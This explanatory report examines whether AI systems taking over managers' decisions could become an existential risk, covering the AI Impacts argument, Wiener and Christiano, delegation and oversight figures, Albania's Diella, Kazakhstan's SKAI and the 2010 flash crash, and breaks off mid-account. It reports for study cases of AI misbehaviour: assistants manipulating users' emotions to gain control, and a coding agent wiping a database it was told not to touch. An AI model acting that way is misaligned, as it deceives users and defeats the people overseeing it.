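# Could AI take over managers' decisions beyond society's control, and is that an existential risk?

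## The argument in outline and where it came from

Companies, governments and armed forces are giving artificial intelligence (AI) systems a growing share of the decisions that managers and officials used to make. Some researchers argue that this could continue until no person or institution can control or undo the result. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

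A retail company might use software that resets prices through the day, screens job applicants, sends out job offers and signs contracts with suppliers. The managers can still overrule any of these decisions, but in practice they read a summary each morning written by the same software. By the time one of them has doubts about a contract, the week's prices and staffing already depend on it. They gave up the decisions one at a time, usually because the software made better decisions or made them for less money. Such a company can still go bankrupt, change its software or face a regulator. The worry is about a world in which the suppliers, the banks and the regulator have also handed their decisions to software.

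Software of this kind is called an AI agent. It carries out a task over many steps and acts through software or machines, while a simple chatbot only answers questions. Alignment is how closely an AI system's goals and conduct match what the people it serves want. A pricing agent that meets its profit target by deceiving customers is badly aligned with an owner who wanted an honest business. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human thinking in nearly every field. In the preface to *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged people to plan for machines that make real-world decisions far better than they do, even though nobody can predict how or when such machines will arrive. The argument about managers' decisions can start from much less capable AI.

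### The five premises

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart gave the argument a compact form in 2024, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. AI Impacts is a research group that collects arguments about the future of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Slightly reworded, the premises are these:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
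2. Where competence matters, people will therefore give most decisions to AI systems.
3. AI systems will often be able to take decisions that nobody gave them, because their superior decision-making will let them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, the future will be bad by human values.

AI Impacts adds that the argument may also work if AI systems are just cheaper or faster than people, not more competent. A pricing program with mediocre judgement could still displace a pricing manager if it can revise every price in the shop while the manager considers one. The group gives the example of driving, where human control may soon become a disadvantage and then a rarity, and suggests the same could happen wherever people now use judgement.

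AI Impacts illustrates the loss of control with a picture of the coronation of Henry VI, who became king of England as a baby. A child monarch has official power but finds it hard to act in his own interests, because the adults around him are so much more competent. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, drew a similar comparison in 2023, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adult to ask, and an applicant who means well looks much the same in interviews and work trials as one who only knows how to seem reasonable. Cotra's child faces a problem of alignment before one of control, because the company would be safe until the child grew up if the right applicant ran it.

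The retail company lost control through delegation alone. Delegation here means giving an AI system the power to make decisions, whether or not a person must still approve them. AI systems might also gain control of decisions that nobody meant to give them. Richard Ngo, another researcher on AI Impacts' page, described in 2024 how this might happen. AI systems working as personal assistants could manipulate their users' emotions and feed them slanted information. Their users would trust them with more and more important tasks, including the design of more advanced AI, until the assistants were effectively running large corporations. The argument does not strictly need this step, since delegation could bring most decisions to AI systems without any manipulation. This step addresses the objection that everyone could simply stop delegating once things looked bad.

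Each premise can fail while the others hold. AI systems might stay worse than people at decisions that depend on trust or local knowledge. If they became better, voters, courts or boards might still keep the decisions and accept worse results. AI systems might make nearly all decisions and never try to take one that nobody assigned to them. People might delegate almost everything and still get what they want, as a taxi passenger does by telling the driver where to go. And a future outside human control might turn out well. Another AI Impacts page, *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, gives a weaker version of the last premise, in which such a future has only "a high chance" of being bad. Even a bad future might not be bad or permanent enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

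Suppose someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five hold is then about 33% (0.8⁵). If the argument doesn't require AI systems to take decisions that nobody gave them, four premises remain and the chance rises to about 41%. The 80% is only for illustration, but a person can find every premise likely and still find the conclusion less likely than not.

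The main objection that AI Impacts records concerns the step from AI making most decisions to people losing control. People do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. A haulage firm's route planner chooses thousands of turnings a day, but the firm still determines where the goods go. This is a good objection to measuring control by the number of decisions, since a left turn would count as much as a merger. It has less force against software that also chooses the customers, negotiates with them and reports on its own results, because the owner then directs the work with fewer and vaguer instructions. Grace had earlier published *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, which lists gaps in a related argument that superhuman AI will gradually come to control the future by gathering power and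 resources. By a gap, Grace means a place where the argument is incomplete and someone may yet complete it, which is a fair way to treat the five premises too.

### From Turing to Christiano

The argument's conclusion is much older than its premises. Around 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester. Turing expected intellectuals to resist thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought such machines would soon outstrip human powers because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). *Mocking AI Panic*, a much later article, quotes other remarks from the same year in which Turing called the prospect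 "remote" but "not astronomically remote". Turing did not explain how superior ability would lead to control.

Norbert Wiener gave one in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He observed that many people laughed at Butler because they assumed humans could always intervene in the workings of a machine they had made. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, highlights Wiener's reply that Butler had known only industrial machines, which supplied power, whereas the machines of 1960 did some thinking and communicating.

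Wiener's argument required only that machines be faster than people, not cleverer. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has finished, when their criticism is no longer useful. His evidence was modest. Checkers programs that learned from earlier games could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

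An off switch does not solve the problem, because the person at the switch has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because the brain gets no feedback about the body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Where people cannot intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they need to make certain beforehand that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this the alignment problem. Wiener returned to it in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), in a passage reprinted by Brain Pickings about leaving a decision to a machine "of which we must ask the right questions in advance".

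In the bottle factory example, one owner loses control over one firm's output, and the creditors put an end to it. Wiener came closer to the larger claim when writing about war. He wrote that a machine that had learned from war games might win on points and sacrifice national survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. His remark about slavery also anticipates the child king. Masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but no slave can be completely both, so he argued that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman owner. Wiener did not explain why everyone would put machines in such a position at once.

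A page circulating under IBM's name, supposedly from a 1979 internal training course, reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision. In *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison traced the image to a Twitter post from February 2017. The person who posted it said that the original came from IBM training and that a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched the company's collection several times and found nothing, though branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives. The page is therefore weak evidence of what IBM taught.

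Its reasoning is still useful because it does not depend on how well computers make decisions. On this view, even a computer that decided better than any manager should not decide, since nobody could hold it accountable. One reply is that whoever gave the computer the decision remains accountable. That works for the retail company as long as someone there knows what the software decided and could have stopped it. The rule does little to predict what companies will do, since a company that follows it may lose business to one that does not.

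Delegation moved to the centre of the argument in 2014, in two posts by Paul Christiano, who became known for work on alignment. *Machine intelligence and capital*, from May, describes a world in which cheap machine intelligence has driven human wages below subsistence. People still matter as decision-makers, but nobody needs their labour, "not even as managers who supply economically useful decisions". In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, from August, Christiano predicted much faster growth, falling wages and, more tentatively, a future no longer shaped by human values alone.

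Christiano's example was PepsiCo. The company serves human interests today because it is made up of people who are legally bound to act for other people. If AI systems managed it autonomously, it could pursue profit as an end in itself, although profit is useful to society only up to a point and nobody values it for its own sake. Christiano doubted that human managers could keep up, even with increasingly elaborate assistants. He asked readers to imagine 7 billion people managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, or 1,000 per person, and then 70 trillion, or 10,000 per person. AI systems left to run themselves would outnumber and outperform those that people managed closely.

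Christiano's argument gives a reason, which Turing and Wiener did not, for people to let go of decisions across a whole economy. It requires only growth and a widening gap in ability, without deception or revolt by machines. Christiano acknowledged that his prediction about values rested on "pretty speculative abstractions". He also thought that, of his three predictions, it was the one that regulation or other coordination was most likely to prevent, with much less loss of welfare than holding back growth or protecting wages. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, cite California's Senate Bill 53, a bill from two US senators and rules under the European Union's AI Act as signs that loss of control now has policymakers' attention.

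### What AI agents were doing by autumn 2026

When Christiano wrote, the idea of machines doing the work of managers was a thought experiment. Some of the best figures on how far delegation has gone since then come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and concern its own staff. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the filing does not define a contribution, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of change than to the value of the code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's share of the code merged into the company's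 products and systems rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). Writing code is quite different from running a company, but managers can also delegate a great deal and keep their role if they set the aim and leave the method to their staff.

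But the boundary between the two kinds of decision is moving. Anthropic tested internally whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. Campbell reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work. On Anthropic's scale, this means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

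*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and operated with full autonomy in none of it. Anthropic relied on Claude to produce these figures. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how the staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation.

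IT之家 also gives figures on how Anthropic supervises its agents. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions they made in August 2026, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Other software reviews the agents' past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

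## When an AI system has taken over a decision

Anthropic can overrule its AI agents, but its reviewers see very few of the agents' transcripts. An organisation can keep the right to decide while its software determines most of the outcomes. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) described the same gap between bosses and their staff in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They called the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. In one of their examples, a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

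In this report, an AI system has taken over a decision when it has real authority over that decision, even if the organisation chart stays the same.

### Why a boss approves what a subordinate proposes

Aghion and Tirole's model has a boss, a subordinate and several possible projects. The boss can carry out one project or none. The projects look alike until someone studies them, and at least one would do serious damage, so a boss who knows nothing about them will not pick one. The subordinate has probability e of learning what every project is worth, and the boss has probability E. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort.

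A boss who has learned the facts picks the project that suits the boss best. A boss who hasn't learned them approves the subordinate's recommendation, because the subordinate's favourite is still worth, on average, a positive share α of B, the value of the boss's own favourite. The subordinate therefore has real authority when only the subordinate has learned the facts. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E and e are the probabilities that the boss and the subordinate learn them. If E is 10% and e is 90%, the subordinate's choice goes through in 81% of cases, even though the boss has the right to reverse it every time.

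In the model, the boss also has less reason to learn the facts when the subordinate is more likely to know them. An informed boss gets B, while an uninformed one can expect eαB, so learning the facts is worth (1 − eα)B. If α is 0.8, that is 60% of B when the subordinate knows the facts half the time, but only 20% when the subordinate always knows them. If an AI system takes the subordinate's place, each improvement in its knowledge directly gives it more real authority and also gives the boss less reason to check, even if nobody is lazy or deceived.

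Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates even when the boss keeps the right to decide. A boss who supervises too many activities has little time to learn about each. Urgent decisions leave no time for a thorough investigation. Superiors also intervene less when several of them must all agree first. AI agents make the first two conditions worse, because one manager may have a great many agents and they work quickly.

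The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, human subordinates show more initiative when the boss is unlikely to overrule them, which in the model is a reason to give up some control, but software doesn't need this encouragement. Second, the boss in the model knows α, the degree to which the subordinate's favourite project serves the boss. With an AI system, α is roughly its alignment, which its owner may have to guess. If the owner overestimates it, they will check the system too little.

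### From advice to action without review

The retail company's contracts with its suppliers can pass to software in four steps:

1. **Advice.** The software compares suppliers, and a manager chooses one.
2. **Approval.** The software chooses a supplier and drafts the contract, but nothing happens until a manager signs.
3. **Veto.** The software will sign the contract at noon unless a manager stops it.
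4. **Action without review.** The software signs, and managers learn of the contract later from a report, if at all.

Managers can stop a contract whether they have to approve it or can only veto it. But when they are too busy to read a proposal, it waits if it needs their approval and goes through if they can only veto it.

The steps describe who has which rights, so they are a poor guide to real authority. A manager who signs every draft unread has given up as much authority as one whose company no longer requires a signature. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes a more demanding standard, that human choices must truly shape the final outcome. If a physician disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, for example, there must be a way to change the result, and the change must take effect. But even with a tool that meets this requirement, a physician who never learns enough to dispute its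 conclusions may leave every decision to it.

### The RAND model

Boards, parliaments and committees make decisions jointly, so a model of one boss and one subordinate does not fully describe them. In April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux, two researchers at RAND, an American non-profit research institution, published a model of joint decisions in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model draws on social choice theory, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) defines as the study of how to combine voters' possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise.

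The model works with coalitions, meaning groups of those who take part in a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members' agreement is enough to settle the matter whatever the others want. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive on losing any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track three things over time:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or how the power to settle decisions is spread across possible groups;
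- the size of the minimal coalitions, or how few members are enough;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, or how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

Suppose a bank's loan committee has five seats and decides by majority. Any three members can settle an application, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The bank then gives some of the seats to AI systems.

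| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI seat reduces the number of all-human coalitions the most, from ten to four. With two AI seats, people still have a majority, but they can settle an application without an AI vote only if all three agree. With three, the AI seats can decide alone, and people need at least one AI vote to settle anything. The number and size of minimal coalitions stay the same throughout, so tracking only those would not reveal the change.

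The table treats the AI seats as separate voters, which may overstate the people's influence. Two seats running the same model might always vote alike. If they did, and each of the three people voted at random, the AI seats would win seven times out of eight, because they would lose only when all three people opposed them.

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, people lose influence in three ways. One is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems fill seats. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the bank cut its committee from five people to three, the ten minimal coalitions of three members would become three coalitions of two, all still made up of people. The third is agenda control, in which AI systems determine which options reach the people who decide.

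An AI system can control the agenda without changing who sits on the committee. Suppose that people hold all five seats, so all ten minimal coalitions are human, but they see only three applications, which an AI system has selected from a hundred. The system has already turned down 97 applicants, and it chose this shortlist from 161,700 possible ones. If the bank has money for one loan, the committee picks one applicant out of three. The system can favour an applicant by adding two weak ones to the shortlist. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle pathway, because people wouldn't know about the options that the AI system left out.

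A human clerk who drew up the shortlist would have the same power, and committees have always depended on clerks. The members can also ask to see the other 97 files. But the example shows that the result of counting coalitions depends on where we say the decision begins. If we count only the vote, the AI system seems to have no influence. Once we include the selection, granting a loan requires the AI system and three committee members, while the AI system can refuse one alone.

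Moon and Boudreaux's model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The bank would reach it if every decision required the agreement of only its chief executive and one AI system. The other managers could still argue in meetings, but their votes would never matter. Moon and Boudreaux want to monitor how far a society is from this state, which they treat as the point where the loss becomes irreversible.

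The mathematics alone doesn't establish that control by a single coalition is irreversible. An absolute monarch with no computer is also a single coalition decisive for every choice, and people have overthrown monarchs. In the interview, Boudreaux gives practical reasons for irreversibility. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems would be costly and complex. People could also lose all their influence while there are still many coalitions. With AI systems in all five seats, the loan committee still has ten minimal coalitions, as it did when people held every seat. The makeup of the coalitions is therefore a better warning sign than how close their number is to one.

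### Advisers, spam filters and autopilots

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. The override rate is the easiest to measure, but it is also easy to misread. If two loan officers each accept all 200 of the software's recommendations, both have an override rate of zero. But if one studies every file and agrees with the software each time, while the other signs without reading, only the first has real authority.

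The other officer may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led to a different decision. Or the officer may be making the same reasonable bet as the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, though the software is deciding in either case. The bank could tell the two officers apart by mixing in a few recommendations it knows are bad. Boudreaux takes a simpler personal precaution and writes down some ideas before asking an AI model, for fear of accepting whatever it offers.

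A spam filter takes over the decision about each message. It acts on thousands of messages without review, and it also controls the agenda, since most people never see what it removes. Yet few people would feel that they had lost anything important, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) helps to explain why. On its account, people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action, as long as they have a practical ability to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. The owner of a mailbox can look in the junk folder, rescue a message and switch the filter off. The same software would be more worrying if it sorted complaints to a bank regulator and deleted the rejected ones, because nobody could then find out which banks had escaped attention.

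*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that driverless vehicles must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents and cannot consult a person first. For those few seconds the autopilot has real authority over steering and braking, and a right to veto its choices would be useless because nobody would have time to use it. The passenger still chooses the destination, much as the haulage firm does with its route planner. Asking which of them is in charge of the journey is therefore too crude, because the autopilot and the passenger decide different things.

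### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of the cabinet. It was to oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama promised that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. Its main responsibility is to assess each bid "independently and objectively", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025).

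More than a year later, this was still mostly a plan. In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement and said the government was ready to start building the electronic system for it. The government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says Diella would gather information about each business from more than 40 public registers, so that companies would no longer have to collect papers. Diella would also oversee the technical specifications, the spending limits and the evaluation of bids, but decision-making would "remain human". 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella.

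Diella had a minister's title in 2026, but nothing in Rama's account suggests that it had yet decided who won a contract. The promise that people will decide concerns formal authority, but if Diella helps write the specification, calculate the spending limit and evaluate the bids, the official who signs the award may be in much the same position as a loan committee with three files.

The people behind the software may have real authority too. Even if the software cannot take a bribe, it can follow rules written by someone who did. Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* notes that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders.

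Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that the actor Anila Bisha has sued the government over the use of her face and voice for Diella's avatar. Bisha told journalists that her contract covered only a digital assistant on the state's online services platform. According to Tirana Times, she has asked for Diella to be suspended as a minister until a court gives its final ruling.

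### AI systems on company boards

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further and gave an AI system a vote on its board. The fund owns many of the country's largest oil, uranium, railway and energy companies, and the president recently put its assets at $96 billion. The AI director, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), joined the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) explains that SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that it can vote on matters including strategy and finance.

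SKAI's exact status is less clear. A Kazakh law firm's article on Mondaq, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors*, cites a notice to the stock exchange that SKAI had become an independent director. Yet Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, of whom four are independent directors, all of them human. It lists SKAI separately as a member. The national railway company, which the fund owns, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis" in the chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* of a draft listing document for the Hong Kong stock exchange.

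SKAI has one of the board's eight votes, so its formal power is limited. If the board decides by a majority of all its members, any five can pass a decision, and there are 56 possible groups of five. SKAI, like every other member, belongs to 35 of them, and the other 21 are all human. Leaving aside any casting vote for the chair, SKAI's vote changes the outcome only when exactly four of the other seven members are in favour. The government also appoints the board and can dismiss its members early, and the prime minister chairs it.

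SKAI may have more influence through its analysis of past decisions. The board considered 79 matters at 21 meetings in 2025, and busy directors could easily come to rely on a system that has analysed every board decision since 2008. There is little public evidence of whether they do. The fund's chief executive said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*), but this does not show whether its vote has ever changed a result.

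Birchall reported on 10 November 2026 that SKAI was still on the board as a pilot, although the country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. The next day the authorities detained the chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. On 1 December the fund got a new chief executive, and the president ordered proposals for reforming it within a month (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). Those reforms could also affect the board, so SKAI's future is uncertain.

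Few other boards have gone this far. Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that some boards have given an AI system a seat and a vote, but called this "very uncommon". AI systems without a vote are spreading faster. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100 index of Britain's largest listed companies to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Lloyds' directors and executives reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyse matters before important meetings. Its role in planning agendas could become a mild form of agenda control, though the directors can presumably still add any items they like.

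Joanne McEnteggart works for IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year. She told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. The AI system has no formal authority, since the directors could ignore it. But if an evenly divided board has agreed to follow its answer, the system decides the questions on which the directors disagree most.

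## What it means for a society to lose control

The argument's fourth premise is that people will lose control of the future if AI systems make most decisions. To test it, we need a definition of "control" that depends on more than who makes most of the decisions. Otherwise, the haulage firm with its route planner would already have lost control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is any state of the world that someone wants. It has to be plausibly attainable, so being unable to travel faster than light isn't a loss of control. The outcome also can't be inevitable. People want the sun to rise tomorrow, and it will, but they don't control it. Achieving a goal by luck isn't enough either, since a lottery winner doesn't control the draw.

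On this definition, a society could lose control if it knew what it wanted but couldn't get it. It could also lose control if software came to determine what it asks for, even if it got everything it asked for.

### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues draw on management studies and on cybernetics, the field Wiener founded, to derive four requirements that anyone must meet to be in control.

People need to be able to set goals and change them. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport might still catch the flight by taking another route, or save the holiday by taking a later flight, but insisting on the original route could mean losing both. AI systems can make goals harder to change. A retail company that has spent heavily on software built to maximise sales may keep pursuing sales after its owners have decided they would prefer steady profits.

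People also need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding how to respond, intervening, and then sensing again. Any part of the loop can fail. Sensing failed in 2018, when an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. A driver who sees ice and keeps to the same speed fails at deciding, and one whose brakes don't work fails at intervening. A loop can also fail while every part works. If a microphone stands in front of its loudspeaker, the amplifier keeps amplifying its own output until nobody can hear the person speaking.

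To stay in control, a society needs responses that match whatever might go wrong. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety in 1956. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that took one reading a year would react too slowly to control the temperature. The capacity to respond also has to be usable when it is needed. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during office hours, so it had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours.

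AI can upset this balance by reducing what an organisation can handle. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants dealt with two-thirds of its customer service chats. It shrank its workforce, but later admitted it had gone too far and started hiring again. AI can also give an organisation more to handle. Courts and scientific journals now face fake evidence and poor papers that take little effort to produce and much more to check.

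Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit those of the whole, though they needn't be identical. If a delivery company pays drivers for each parcel they scan at the right address, a driver can scan a parcel, keep it and still be paid. Even parts that share a higher goal can work against each other. Two booksellers on Amazon used software that set each one's price based on the other's, and together the programs raised the price of one book above $23 million, which nobody would pay.

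Improving all four at once is often impossible. A delivery company that dictates every turn keeps its drivers closely aligned with its plan, but it can't benefit from a driver's knowledge that a bridge is closed. An AI agent with more discretion can handle more surprises, but it can also do more damage if its goals are slightly wrong.

### Whose control, and over what

Most definitions of loss of control are narrower and concern the AI system itself. Stix and colleagues quote several. A RAND report on emergencies describes situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report uses the term only for cases where AI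 systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

The same event can count as loss of control under one of these definitions but not another. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The European definition, read literally, covers this case because nobody could reliably direct the agent, but the International AI Safety Report's definition excludes it because regaining control was simple.

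A developer who has to keep a model in check needs a definition of this kind. But controlling an AI system is different from controlling the outcome, and people can lose either one without losing the other. Suppose the retail company's software obeys every instruction and has a working off switch, but the company has dismissed everybody who knew how to set prices or deal with suppliers. The company still controls the software, but it can no longer run its shops any other way or tell whether the software is running them well.

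Safety engineers already think about control in this broader way. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) treat people and machines as a single system that must stay within safety limits. Control is lost when the system leaves those limits, which can happen even if every component works as its designers intended.

The International AI Safety Report also distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people in charge, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) names competitive pressure and strong trust in AI systems' decisions as causes of passive loss. The argument about managers' decisions mainly concerns passive loss.

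It also matters who has lost control, and at what level. If a delivery driver steals a truck full of parcels, the driver is in control and the company has lost control of one delivery, but it can still make the others. If an earthquake stopped most of its drivers, the company would lose control of deliveries altogether. Chin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Titanic, which could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments. The iceberg ruptured five, so a loss of control over compartments became a loss of control over the ship. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York.

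Suppose software draws up the staff rotas in every shop. The shop managers have lost control over staffing, but their companies may control costs better than ever. If the software cuts everyone's hours, society might lose control over something else it wants, such as steady work for people with families. Society sets such goals through elections, laws and public bodies. It has lost control over working hours if voters and parliaments can no longer agree on what they want, or if none of their decisions reliably affects the rotas.

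People can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces in 2025, according to a survey that Chin and colleagues cite. A fault at one of the three could disrupt many companies at once without any AI system gaining from it. Similarly, a court overwhelmed by fake evidence loses control, but nobody gains it. By contrast, Barrett and colleagues mention "control inversion", in which AI systems come to control the people who were supposed to control them, much as the adults around a child king gain power as he loses it. Looking only for AI systems that seek power would therefore miss some of the ways the fourth premise could come true.

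### How severe and how lasting

An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls loss of control "poorly defined to date". Earlier writers often treated it as a threshold, with a sufficiently capable system either under human control or not. *Signals in the Noise* treats it as a matter of degree, in how bad it is and in how it unfolds over time.

Stix and colleagues have tried to put numbers on the degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They grade a scenario by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gives three classes:

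- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion, which is what the US government's $1 billion threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event comes to after inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great harm and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

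The logarithmic scale runs from 0, for $1 of damage, to 100, for $550 trillion, and each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. The upper limit for a deviation is 62, and the least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. Stix and colleagues conclude that researchers generally reserve "loss of control" for events worse than anything AI had yet caused. They would class the wiped database as a deviation.

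The numbers have a serious limitation, which Stix and colleagues acknowledge. They used the same estimate of economic damage for severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both, and the graph can't show harm that is mild but permanent. They also left out human disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to influence what happens to them, because it is too uncertain. If software ran every company profitably and nobody could change its course, there might be no economic damage to measure. Severity and persistence would still be the right things to assess, but dollars would be a poor measure of either.

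### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cause a collapse in US share prices that was mostly over in about half an hour. The programs involved were simple by today's standards, and Chin and colleagues describe them as standard algorithms, not AI. But the case is unusually well documented. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the findings at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records.

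Traders were already nervous that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The fund was selling to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

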